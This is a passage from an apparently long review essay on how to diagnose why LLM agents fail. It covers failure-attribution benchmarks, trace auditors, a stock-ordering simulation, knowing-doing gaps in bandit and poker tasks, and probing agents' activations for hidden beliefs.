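| Best of three ways of prompting | 11–24% | 4–18% |
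| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

Grafting had higher step accuracy than the best prompt for every model on both sets, but it did not always have higher agent accuracy. For example, with Qwen 2.5 7B on long traces, agent accuracy was 32% with grafting and 64% with the best prompt.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. This may be true, but the comparison somewhat favours the probes, which were trained on labelled traces from the same benchmark, while the prompted models had no such training. A probe could pick up patterns in the labels, such as the labelled step tending to come early or belong to the planner. Chen and colleagues found that decisive failures in their own Magentic-One traces were heavily concentrated in the early steps. A probe given only the step number and the agent's name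 would show how well such patterns alone can predict the labels, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one. They also trained a probe at every place in the network and don't say how they chose which result to report. If they took the best result on the test traces, the probe figures are too high.

Grafting has a similar problem. It needs no labels for the new trace, but it needed them to choose the locator heads, and it then steers the model to print whatever those heads indicate. On the long traces, the grafted Qwen model with half a billion parameters found the right step in 8 of 28 runs, as many as Sonnet 5. I doubt that such a small model follows a long trace as well as Sonnet 5 does. It seems more likely that the result comes from regularities in the labels, or from luck, since there were so few traces.

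### Fuller traces, dependency graphs and reruns

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from these outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs, with the complete input to every step, the agents' instructions and a runnable copy of the system.

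With full traces, an LLM that could look up individual entries found the right step 30% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% without both the inputs and the description of the system. Its accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. The inputs matter because they show what information an agent had when it acted. Without them, if a fact is missing from an agent's answer, you can't tell whether the agent ignored the fact or never received it.

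Early errors were hard to find even with full traces. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% when the labelled step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may look reasonable until something goes wrong much later.

Several teams have tried to trace the failure back from its symptoms by drawing a graph of which steps depended on which. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, DCFA, a model first lists everything that looks slightly wrong. It links one step to a later one if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then picks a step it suspects and examines the neighbouring steps in the graph, imagining how the run would have ended if each had been correct. Across six models, DCFA's accuracy averaged 45% on the short traces and 21% on the long ones, compared with 32% and 17% for the best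 earlier method tested. Imagining the corrections raised accuracy on the whole benchmark only from 30% to 33%, but increased the time per trace from about 32 seconds to 300.

Liao and colleagues also trace errors through a graph, and add a separate search for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Their method reached 50% on the short traces and 33% on the long ones with GPT-4o, an older model. Without the loop search, the short-trace figure fell to 33%. Like DCFA, the method uses a model to predict what a correction would do, without rerunning the agents to check. When several corrections look sufficient, it uses written rules about responsibility, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. These rules may help partly because they match the annotators' conventions.

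A different approach is to shorten the trace before an LLM reads it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a network on successful runs to reproduce the features of normal steps. Their filter, DuoTrace, treats steps that the network reproduces badly as suspicious. It gives the LLM only the most suspicious 20% and the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. This raised step accuracy for all six attribution methods they tried, by 7.7 points on average. GPT-5 improved the most, from 16% to 30% over the whole benchmark.

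Actual reruns are a more direct test than imagined ones. Chen and colleagues let their LLM restart the system at the steps it suspected and check whether a change there made a difference. This raised the number of steps it identified correctly from 67 to 73 out of 220. FAMAS reruns the whole failed task many times and looks for actions that correlate with failure. In the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it found the right step in 41% of long traces, more than any other method they tested, but in only 24% of short ones. FAMAS also needs the correct answer to the task to tell which reruns succeeded.

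| Method | Model | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Prompt only (Zheng and colleagues) | Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| DCFA (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 48% | 24% |
| Error graph and loop search (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 50% | 33% |
| DuoTrace with an existing method, CORRECT (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-plus | 59% | 31% |

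The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first two use only about half of the traces. Still, a plain prompt to a 2026 model did about as well as elaborate methods built around older models. None of these papers tests the elaborate methods with the newer models, so it's unclear whether combining the two would work better than either alone.

### When experts choose different steps

All these scores are based on the assumption that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in its benchmark, MP-Bench. Three experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, independently reviewed 289 runs. For every step, each expert said whether it helped cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. Reviewing a long run took about 31 minutes, and a short one about 14.

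All three experts marked only 16% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two marked 28%, and only one marked the remaining 56%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. One expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts their decision to start by writing code and so places the mistake later.

In and colleagues then had each model read a run three times. They ranked the steps by how often the model marked them and compared this ranking with the three experts' ranking, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and gives most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Mixing models from different companies raised the long-run score to as much as 0.50. They argue from these results that models had seemed bad at attribution mainly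 because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

That seems partly right. If three competent people would choose three different steps, a model can reasonably pick one of them and still score zero. But 0.44 is far below 1, and the experts' task made disagreement easier. They marked any step that contributed to the failure, with no shared rule for what a correct run looks like, so a strict expert would mark many more steps than a lenient one.

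A precise definition removes some of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a rule for choosing a single step. Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent. This is decent, but annotators still had to settle the final label by discussion in a fair number of runs. Nobody knows how many of a model's "errors" on Who&When fall in such runs.

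### Audits that score every stage

An auditor can check every decision in a run instead of looking for one decisive step. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that build machine-learning models by preparing the data, constructing the input features and choosing a model. Their auditor reads the log and scores each decision for appropriateness, consistency, completeness, efficiency and risk.

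They took 25 decisions on each of five datasets and planted faults in 15 of each 25. Typical faults were data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training, shuffling data whose order in time matters, and using a large neural network on a tiny dataset. The auditor caught 68 of the 75 faults and raised 5 false alarms on the 50 sound decisions. It caught leakage on all five datasets and did well on time-order mistakes. It was weaker on subtle faults in how the agent had encoded categories as numbers, missing three of those on a credit dataset. They don't give separate detection rates for these types of fault.

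In another test, the auditor had to classify 60 short pieces of reasoning, 12 of each kind. Du and colleagues compared it with simple keyword rules and with a plain judge built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the numbers each got right:

| Kind of reasoning | Auditor | Keyword rules | Plain LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Invented fact | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Logical contradiction | 11 | 1 | 2 |
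| Wrong number | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Action that doesn't match the reasoning | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The auditor could check claims against logged results and code, which probably explains much of its lead. It did worst at recognising actions that contradicted the agent's reasoning, finding only half of them, and this category matters most for telling a bad choice from a bad assessment.

But these results provide little evidence about LLM auditors. Although Du and colleagues describe the auditor as an LLM judge, the version they tested used fixed rules, with random noise added to the scores for decisions. When they repeated the fault-detection test with 500 different random seeds, only 14% of the repeats did as well as their reported result, though the average was close to it.

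The reliability of the auditor's alarms also depends on how common faults are. In this test, 60% of the decisions were faulty. If only 5% had been, and the auditor still caught 91% of faults and wrongly flagged 10% of sound decisions, about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied naturally occurring failures in six systems where LLM agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. After reading 720 logs, they defined ten kinds of failure across three phases, and an automated auditor then checked 14,400 cases for them. In the comprehension phase, agents stated unsupported facts about the patient or the image in 17% of cases. In one case, an agent mistook the label on a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp, and the later discussion relied on that mistake. In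 the discussion phase, agents repeated their initial views in 98% of cases. In the decision phase, the auditor found that answers relied on an agent's role instead of the evidence in 29% of cases, and that a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority view in 5%.

These phases match the stages of a decision more closely than step numbers do. But the rates measure how often something happened, not how often it caused a wrong answer. Repetition occurred in 98% of cases, so it can't explain why some cases failed and others didn't.

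Zhu and colleagues had three medical experts check the auditor on 400 cases, half of which it had flagged. By majority vote, the experts judged 48 of the 200 flags wrong and found 6 missed failures among the 200 unflagged cases. From this, Zhu and colleagues report that the auditor detects 96.5% of failures, but that figure depends on the even split between flagged and unflagged cases. The auditor flagged suppressed minority views in only 5% of cases. If the same error rates held there, it would catch about 58% of them, because 3% of the much larger unflagged group would be missed failures.

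### Planted and natural faults

The AutoML auditor's 91% looks far better than any result on Who&When. One reason is that the auditor judged decisions one at a time, whereas attribution means picking a single step from a whole run. Planted faults may also be easier to find, because the people who plant them choose from a list of known mistakes and the detector often works from the same list. Du and colleagues report that the seven faults their auditor missed had descriptions with no explicit sign of a known mistake. Natural errors may lack such signs too, and they often occur alongside other errors.

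*Diagnosing with Insights* introduced AgentErrata, a benchmark of 303 traces. Each trace is a successful run altered with a planted fault, of one of ten types, that made the task fail. The paper tested three models with two plain prompts on AgentErrata and on both parts of Who&When. The prompts did worse on AgentErrata in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which is some evidence that planted faults are not generally easier to find. GPT-5.1 found at most 3% of the planted faults, but up to 26% of the labelled steps in short Who&When traces.

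By contrast, AgentScope, a detector with a separate check for each of the same ten types, beat the better plain prompt by 16 to 27 points on the planted faults. On Who&When, it ranged from one point worse to ten points better. *Diagnosing with Insights* attributes part of this gap to labelling, since Who&When usually marks the first mistake and AgentScope looks for the one with the greatest effect. That is plausible, but using the same list of types to plant and detect faults would produce the same pattern. So planted faults are easier for a detector designed with those faults in mind, but not easy in general.

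### From a step to a stage

Even when a method finds the right step, the developer still doesn't know which stage of the decision failed there. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides a time step into six operations: the agent retrieves relevant context from its memory, reasons about it, makes a plan, picks an action from the plan, carries it out with a tool, and updates its memory. A mistake in any of these operations can make the step the decisive error. The trace normally contains the observation, the action, the result and whatever reasoning the agent wrote down, and the rest happens inside the model.

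Failure taxonomies help to narrow this down. The categories in *Diagnosing with Insights* can be matched with the stages of a decision roughly as follows:

| Category | Likely stage | How firm is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information in the input | Representation | Firm, if the trace records the full input |
| Overlooked or irrelevant context | Representation | Uncertain: the agent may have noticed the information and given it little weight |
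| Instruction not followed | Representation, valuation or action selection | Mostly a guess |
| Stopping too early, or repeating steps | Outcome evaluation | Uncertain: a bad plan or a lost memory can look the same |
| Action that contradicts the reasoning | Action selection | Fair, if the written reasoning really led to the action |
| Wrong use of a tool | Action selection | Uncertain: the agent may have misunderstood what the tool does |
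| Tool crashes | Possibly none | The fault may lie outside the agent |

The firm match in the first row depends on the kind of record Chen and colleagues collected. With the agent's full input, a developer can check whether it included the right airport.

Bad planning is harder to assign to a stage. An agent can make a bad plan because it misunderstood the task, or because it made an error of valuation, either misjudging which approach would work or prioritizing the wrong thing.

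To detect an action that contradicts the reasoning, AgentScope has an LLM check whether the stated purpose of the previous step matches the tool call that followed. A mismatch between these two pieces of text doesn't establish that the agent had settled on the right option and then failed to carry it out, because the written purpose may not be what drove the choice.

Sorting faults by type is also error-prone in practice. On AgentErrata, AgentScope named the right type in 42 to 46% of runs, counting a run as correct if any of the types it proposed was right. A plain LLM judge named the right type in about 20%. AgentScope found the right step in 28 to 35% of runs, so it got both the step and the type right in at most about a third. Its designers had defined these faults themselves.

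A complete trace of the flight agent that wrote "San Francisco" in its plan would include the customer's message with the word "Seattle". A careful annotator would mark the plan as the decisive step and classify the error as overlooked context. That classification would be correct if the agent had missed the word, but not if it had read the word and preferred the cheaper flight.

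## Can behaviour show whether an agent misread the situation or chose badly?

A final score can't show whether the flight agent misread the situation or chose badly, because the agent fails the task either way. To tell which happened from behaviour alone, a researcher needs to know how well the agent could have done with the information it had, and what it believed when it acted.

An all-knowing reference doesn't help show whether an agent misread the situation. Suppose an agent that runs a shop orders too little stock just before demand rises. A reference policy, a decision rule used for comparison, could read next month's sales from the simulator and order exactly enough. The agent would do worse, but partly because it couldn't see the future. The comparison therefore mixes what the agent didn't know with what it knew and didn't act on. Deb and Krishnan point out in *STOCKTAKE* (2026) that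 earlier business simulations have this problem because their references read hidden data or choose their orders in hindsight.

Deb and Krishnan built a fair reference policy, a near-optimal decision rule that uses only the information available to the agent. If an agent does worse than this policy, the cause can't be hidden information, but it could still be poor inference, because two readers can draw different conclusions from the same report. They therefore also grade what the agent writes about its situation.

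### Twenty-six weeks of ordering stock

In STOCKTAKE, an LLM agent orders goods for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Each week it reads a report on stock, sales, shipments, freight prices, waiting times at the port, traffic through the Suez Canal, suppliers and quality checks. It can ship goods by sea for a base price of $4 a unit, which takes about three weeks, or by air for $15, which takes one. Every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and every unit that a customer wants but can't get costs $20, so an agent that notices trouble early can deal with it at little cost.

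Six hidden factors drive these costs: demand, a supplier's reliability, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the canal. Each moves at random between normal and bad conditions, and the agent normally sees only symptoms. Some are noisy and others are ambiguous. For example, the first week of a real canal closure looks exactly like a false alarm. The agent's orders never affect the hidden factors, so Deb and Krishnan could fix each scenario's 26 weeks of events in advance and give every policy the same ones. They chose 50 scenarios, leaving out those in which reading the symptoms hardly mattered.

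The fair reference policy uses a Bayes filter, a calculation that keeps a probability for each possible hidden condition and revises it as evidence arrives. For factor $i$, with hidden condition $x^i_t$ in week $t$ and symptoms $y^i_1,\dots,y^i_t$ so far, it tracks

$$b^i_t(x)=P(x^i_t=x\mid y^i_1,\dots,y^i_t)$$

Each week, the filter estimates how the condition may have changed since the last report, then raises the probability of conditions that would make the new symptom likely. The policy draws about 200 possible futures from these probabilities, tries a short list of orders and protective measures in each, and picks the option with the lowest average cost. Because this process involves chance, Deb and Krishnan average the policy's cost over 20 runs.

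At the other end of the scale is a floor policy that ignores the symptoms. Every week, it orders enough to bring stock plus incoming shipments up to about 93 units. An agent's skill is its saving over the floor as a share of the reference's saving:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{floor}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{floor}}-C_{\text{reference}}}$$

In one scenario, the floor policy spent $9,101, the reference spent $6,932, and an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. The agent's skill was $(9101-8539)/(9101-6932)=0.26$, meaning it saved about a quarter of what the reference saved by reading the symptoms. Skill can fall below 0, and it can exceed 1 because the reference is only near-optimal and its outcomes are sometimes unlucky.

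The agent must write a rationale for every order, so each run contains 26 statements of what it thought was going on. A small LLM without access to the hidden conditions read each statement and listed the factors that the agent described as current problems. Deb and Krishnan call an unbroken stretch of bad weeks in one factor a stress episode, and they count the episode as detected if the agent names that factor at any point after it starts.

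| Model | Episodes detected | Average delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Median skill | Runs cheaper than the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected most of the problems, usually in the week they began. Yet two of them did worse on average than a rule that ignores every symptom. Some very bad runs lowered DeepSeek's average, but its typical run did slightly better than that rule.

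### Doing too little and doing too much

The run with a skill of 0.26 is an example of doing too little. In week 16, the agent correctly reported that the port was congested, and it skipped its sea order to wait for conditions to ease. The congestion lasted through week 24, while demand rose. By week 22 the agent had no stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit, which it counted as four to five weeks of cover. Those units were delayed by the congestion it had reported. Weeks 21 to 24 each ended with empty shelves and made up about a third of the run's total cost. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

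DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted in a scenario where the canal closed for weeks 4 and 5. It identified the closure, fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in goods and ordered 80 more units by sea. Customers were buying only about 20 units a week, and 117 were already on their way. In week 6 the agent correctly wrote that the canal was reopening, but by then it had to pay for the surplus. Its skill was −1.45, though a customs hold in weeks 6 and 7 may account for some of the cost.

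Deb and Krishnan found both patterns in other runs. In all nine scenarios where Claude Sonnet 5 scored below the floor, it spent more on air freight alone than the amount by which its total cost exceeded the floor's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was mostly overreacting to real problems. GPT-5.4 rarely used the protective measures. In 63% of the scenarios with serious quality problems, it never paid for an inspection, even though it named the problem in its rationales.

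But GPT-5.4 may have been right not to inspect. At the worst quality level, about 6% of units are defective, and an inspection recovers about 70% of those, or 0.84 units on average in a batch of 20. Each recovered unit saves $15 in rework and at most $20 for a missed sale, so a $40 inspection saves at most about $29 on average. So an agent that names a problem and does nothing about it hasn't necessarily failed to act on what it knows.

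### Limits of the stock-ordering results

Each model played each scenario only once, so a single score could partly be due to luck. The differences between the models' averages are probably too large to be explained by luck, but individual cases are weaker evidence.

Deb and Krishnan also measured how often shelves ran empty in weeks when the agent had correctly named a current problem. In the scenarios with long port congestion, the rate was 34 to 43%. This is a poor measure of how often agents fail to act on what they know. For every model, shortages were more common in the bad weeks it diagnosed than in the ones it missed (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), probably because severe trouble is easier to notice and harder to withstand. Even air freight takes a week, so no order placed after the agent first named a problem could have prevented a shortage that same week. The measure also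 doesn't count overspending, and Grok 4.5 did worse than the floor despite having the lowest rate of these shortages.

Comparing the agents with the reference policy isn't entirely fair, either, because the policy's filter uses the simulator's true probabilities, while the agents' prompt describes the factors only in words. For example, the filter uses the exact 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week, up to a maximum length. An agent that expects the port to clear soon could be reasoning sensibly from the prompt's vaguer description.

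The detection figures also include no penalty for false alarms, so an agent that named all six factors every week would detect every episode. If DeepSeek and Grok spent money on problems that didn't exist, they misread the situation, and a high detection rate wouldn't reveal it. Deb and Krishnan checked Claude Sonnet 5's air orders against real disruptions, but they based their explanation for the two weakest models on reading individual traces.

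### Correct calculations and greedy choices

Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where an agent acts against a correct assessment that it has stated or that they can decode from its activations. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap from outside in a setting where a formula gives the right choice. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, here coloured buttons. It has to weigh pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better. A standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives button $i$ the score

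$$\text{UCB}_i=\bar r_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is its average payoff so far, $n_i$ is how often the agent has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down this rule, compute the scores and act on them, for 50 rounds in each of 64 problems. They counted a rationale as correct if its highest-scoring button was the true one. They called a choice optimal if the model pressed that button, and greedy if it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. If the two were the same button, the choice counted as optimal. These are shares of all decisions:

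| Rationale | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Schmied and colleagues report the share of correct rationales as 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix, in both the 2025 version of their paper and the 2026 conference version. The breakdown above comes from the 2026 version, and its first row adds up to 90%. Among decisions with a correct rationale, 64% were greedy and 24% optimal.

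The gap is large, but a greedy choice can differ from the optimal one only while some button remains untried. In those rounds, the model could earn a correct rationale just by noting that an untried button has an infinite score. So most of the gap comes from the models' failure to try new buttons. When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button first, they performed much better, and the 27B model came close to matching the UCB rule.

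Their example response also suggests that the failure came before the action. The model had tried only the blue and green buttons. It gave the others infinite scores, with a note that it would explore them later. It then contradicted those scores by naming green as the button with the highest score, and pressed green.

They then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the smaller 2B and 9B models on their own reasoning, rewarding them for the payoffs they earned. The trained models generally lost less payoff relative to always pressing the best button, although the untrained 9B model did better in one comparison. The share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. It also copied the most frequent action in its history less often. When that action had up to ten repetitions, the rate fell from 70% to 35%. A bonus for trying new buttons during training raised the share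 tried from 50% to 70%.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. However, they measured the gap only in the untrained 27B model, because the smaller models struggled to compute the scores. Training clearly made the models explore more, but we don't know whether it made them follow their own calculations more often.

Other models fail in different proportions, and for small ones like Qwen2.5-7B, the larger problem is getting the calculation right. In a similar test with three options, *PaperGuide* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B gave a correct rationale in only 14% of decisions, and a version trained to read papers did so in 17%. When their rationales were correct, the two models chose the correct action about 42% and 50% of the time, respectively.

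Reasoning before acting seems to help models act on their judgements. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that required an external tool. It took the share of cases where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. For Qwen3-235B, the difference was 42.6 points in the ordinary version and 2.0 in the reasoning version. The reasoning version may still have had mismatches, because the two kinds cancel out in the subtraction.

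### Reading the agent's conclusion

An agent's actions can seem to contradict its stated conclusions because of how a researcher extracts those conclusions. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied LLM agents playing poker, using a program that searched their reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5's actions contradicted its conclusions 26% of the time. But players often consider several moves before settling on one, and the program often picked up the wrong one. When the agent had to write its decision on a separate labelled line, the mismatch fell to 0.7%. The agent wrote that line shortly before acting, so it had little more to do than copy it.

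Wang found a larger gap between the reasoning and the conclusion. The agent had to write down its chance of winning, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in, a rule from the prompt for comparing the two, and its decision. Of 653 errors by Claude Haiku 4.5, 38% involved a poor estimate of its chances, and 33% were decisions that contradicted the rule it had just written. The rest were close decisions. In one case, the agent should have raised if its chance of winning was above about 22%. It estimated 42% but only called, because the hand seemed marginal.

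All but one of the 218 decisions that broke the rule were too cautious. If the agent were just bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, such mistakes fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. This looks more like a problem of valuation than of action selection, since the agent seems to prefer safe moves to those the rule favours. DeepSeek-Reasoner, by contrast, rarely broke the rule, and its errors came mostly from poor estimates and close calls.

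### Did the stated belief drive the action?

All these results depend on what the agent wrote, which may leave out something it used or include something it didn't. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this using only models' outputs. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability covers everything the model used, then knowing both the probability and the decision shouldn't predict who is ill any better than knowing the probability alone.

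Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, but recommends treatment mainly for those who turn out to be ill. Its decisions must then reflect information missing from its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found such information in models' decisions, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that more capable models act more consistently with their stated probabilities.

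Passing this test doesn't prove that the stated belief drove the decision, because a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would also pass. So Yamin and colleagues also check whether the model's choices shift steadily towards actions suited to illness as its stated probability of illness rises.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much each kind of failure costs. They used problems in which the correct probability $p^*$ and the cost of every mistake are known. Let $L(a,p^*)$ be the expected cost of action $a$. The agent takes action $\hat a$, the best action is $a^*$, and the best action if the agent's stated probability were true is $a^{\hat p}$. Then

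$$\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{total loss}}=\underbrace{L(a^{\hat p},p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}}+\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^{\hat p},p^*)}_{\text{residual}}$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a customer will cancel a trip. A refundable ticket costs $50 extra. A nonrefundable ticket loses $200 if the customer cancels, which is an expected loss of $60, so the refundable ticket is better by $10. An agent that believed the chance was 20% would expect to lose only $40 on the nonrefundable ticket and should prefer it.

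| Stated chance | Ticket bought | Total loss | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nonrefundable | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| 30% | Nonrefundable | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| 20% | Refundable | $0 | $10 | −$10 |

The first agent misjudged the situation, and the second chose badly given its stated belief. The third did better than its stated belief implied, which suggests that it acted on a different belief or was lucky.

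Sun and colleagues gave models data on past cases and asked them separately for a probability and a decision. With enough reasoning, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no losses on the easiest problems. When each case had five features, Claude's and Gemini's losses came mainly from wrong beliefs. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large residuals even on the easiest problems.

A residual may mean that the model chose badly, or that it acted on a probability other than the one it reported. To distinguish these causes, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a probability and asked only for the decision. With reasoning, it reliably chose the action that the probability implied, so its earlier residuals probably came from a mismatch between the probability it reported and the one it used. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action only 87 to 90% of the time, which suggests that it had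 difficulty with the choice itself.

In these results, strong models lose the most performance when forming beliefs, whereas in STOCKTAKE they lose the most after forming them. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. STOCKTAKE gives an agent credit for merely naming a problem but requires it to plan weeks ahead, while Sun and colleagues ask for an exact probability followed by a simple choice.

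### What a correct statement rules out

If an agent correctly states the problem before it acts, we know the information reached it. The STOCKTAKE agent that stopped ordering had mentioned the port congestion in its own text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three more direct cases, in which a model navigating a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also finds a gap between beliefs and actions in games, both for stated beliefs and for beliefs decoded from activations.

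The reverse inference is much weaker, because an agent that never mentions the port may still have taken it into account. We therefore can't treat the 12 to 16% of episodes that the STOCKTAKE agents missed as misreadings.

The comparison between the four models also mostly holds up. They named nearly the same share of problems but differed enormously in cost, so a failure to notice problems can't explain the difference. I am less sure of Deb and Krishnan's conclusion that the failures are concentrated in control, meaning what the agent does with its beliefs. The agents may have misjudged how severe a problem was or how long it would last, and either mistake would be an error in the beliefs themselves.

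Even when an agent reads the situation correctly, this kind of behaviour doesn't show whether the fault lies in valuation or action selection. When Claude Sonnet 5 stopped ordering, it wrote that another order would only add to an oversized pipeline, and its action followed from that. It either expected the 104 units too soon or undervalued a further order. A developer could add the filter's forecast for the port to the week 22 report and rerun the agent many times from there. If the agent then usually ordered more, the missing forecast would be the likely cause. If it still ordered nothing, the developer would have reason to examine how it values the order.

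## Does the agent hold a correct picture of the problem internally?

An agent can take things into account without writing them down, so its text alone isn't enough to test the representation stage. A researcher who knows the right answer can also train a probe to look for a particular fact in the agent's activations.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the flight agent can tell which customers are likely to change their plans. The researcher writes 1,000 conversations with simulated customers, half of whom have firm plans. No customer says so outright, because a probe could then simply pick up the words. The agent handles each conversation, and the researcher records its activations $h$ at the last token before it chooses a ticket. A linear probe turns these numbers into a probability for each possible answer:

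$$\hat b=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+c)$$

Each answer's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training sets the weights $W$ and the constants $c$. The researcher might train the probe on 650 conversations, use 150 to choose settings such as the layer, and test it on the remaining 200.

If the probe does well on the unseen conversations, information about the customer's plans was available in a simple form just before the agent chose, though the agent may not have used it. But the probe may have learned something that only accompanies the right answer, such as the layout of the prompt, which misled a probe in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026).

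A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing, at another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The result also depends on when the probe is applied. In the grid-world study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a probe found the agent's exact position in 35% of cases before the agent reasoned and in 13% afterwards. A probe's failure is more informative if the probe has succeeded on similar cases.

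### Three games with hidden facts

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu applied this method to three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). They used games because the experimenter knows the right answer, which is hidden from the player.

In the matrix games, the agent and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. The agent sees the table and all earlier moves but not the opponent's strategy, which is a fixed probability of playing A. The second game is an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, a simple card game. Three players each get one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among those who haven't folded wins. In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one, the chameleon, know which word is the secret. Each player gives a one-word clue. The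 chameleon tries to blend in and guess the word, while the others try to identify the chameleon.

Sobotka and colleagues recorded activations just before the agent acted. They also asked the model about the same hidden fact in words, and compared the two answers on games that the probe hadn't trained on:

| Game | Hidden fact | More accurate belief |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | How often the opponent plays A | Decoded |
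| Matrix games | The Nash equilibrium | Decoded |
| Poker | An opponent's card | Decoded |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Decoded |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Stated |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. When the models described the equilibrium in words, they were less accurate than if they had always guessed the average strategy.

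The secret word is an exception because Sobotka and colleagues couldn't use an ordinary probe for it. They attribute this to the words having no natural order, but a bigger obstacle is probably that their 1,168 games covered 73 lists of 16 words, so each word was the secret about once. A classifier with one class per word would have been tested only on words it hadn't seen as answers in training. Instead, they measured how closely the direction of the activations matched the model's own internal code for each word, which required no training. The result is therefore better evidence of a poor readout than of what the models knew.

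Training also matters for the other four comparisons. The probes learned from up to 2,600 games labeled with correct answers, while the models had to answer in words without any examples. Some of the gap may come from a bias in how the models answer, which can be corrected without examining their internals.

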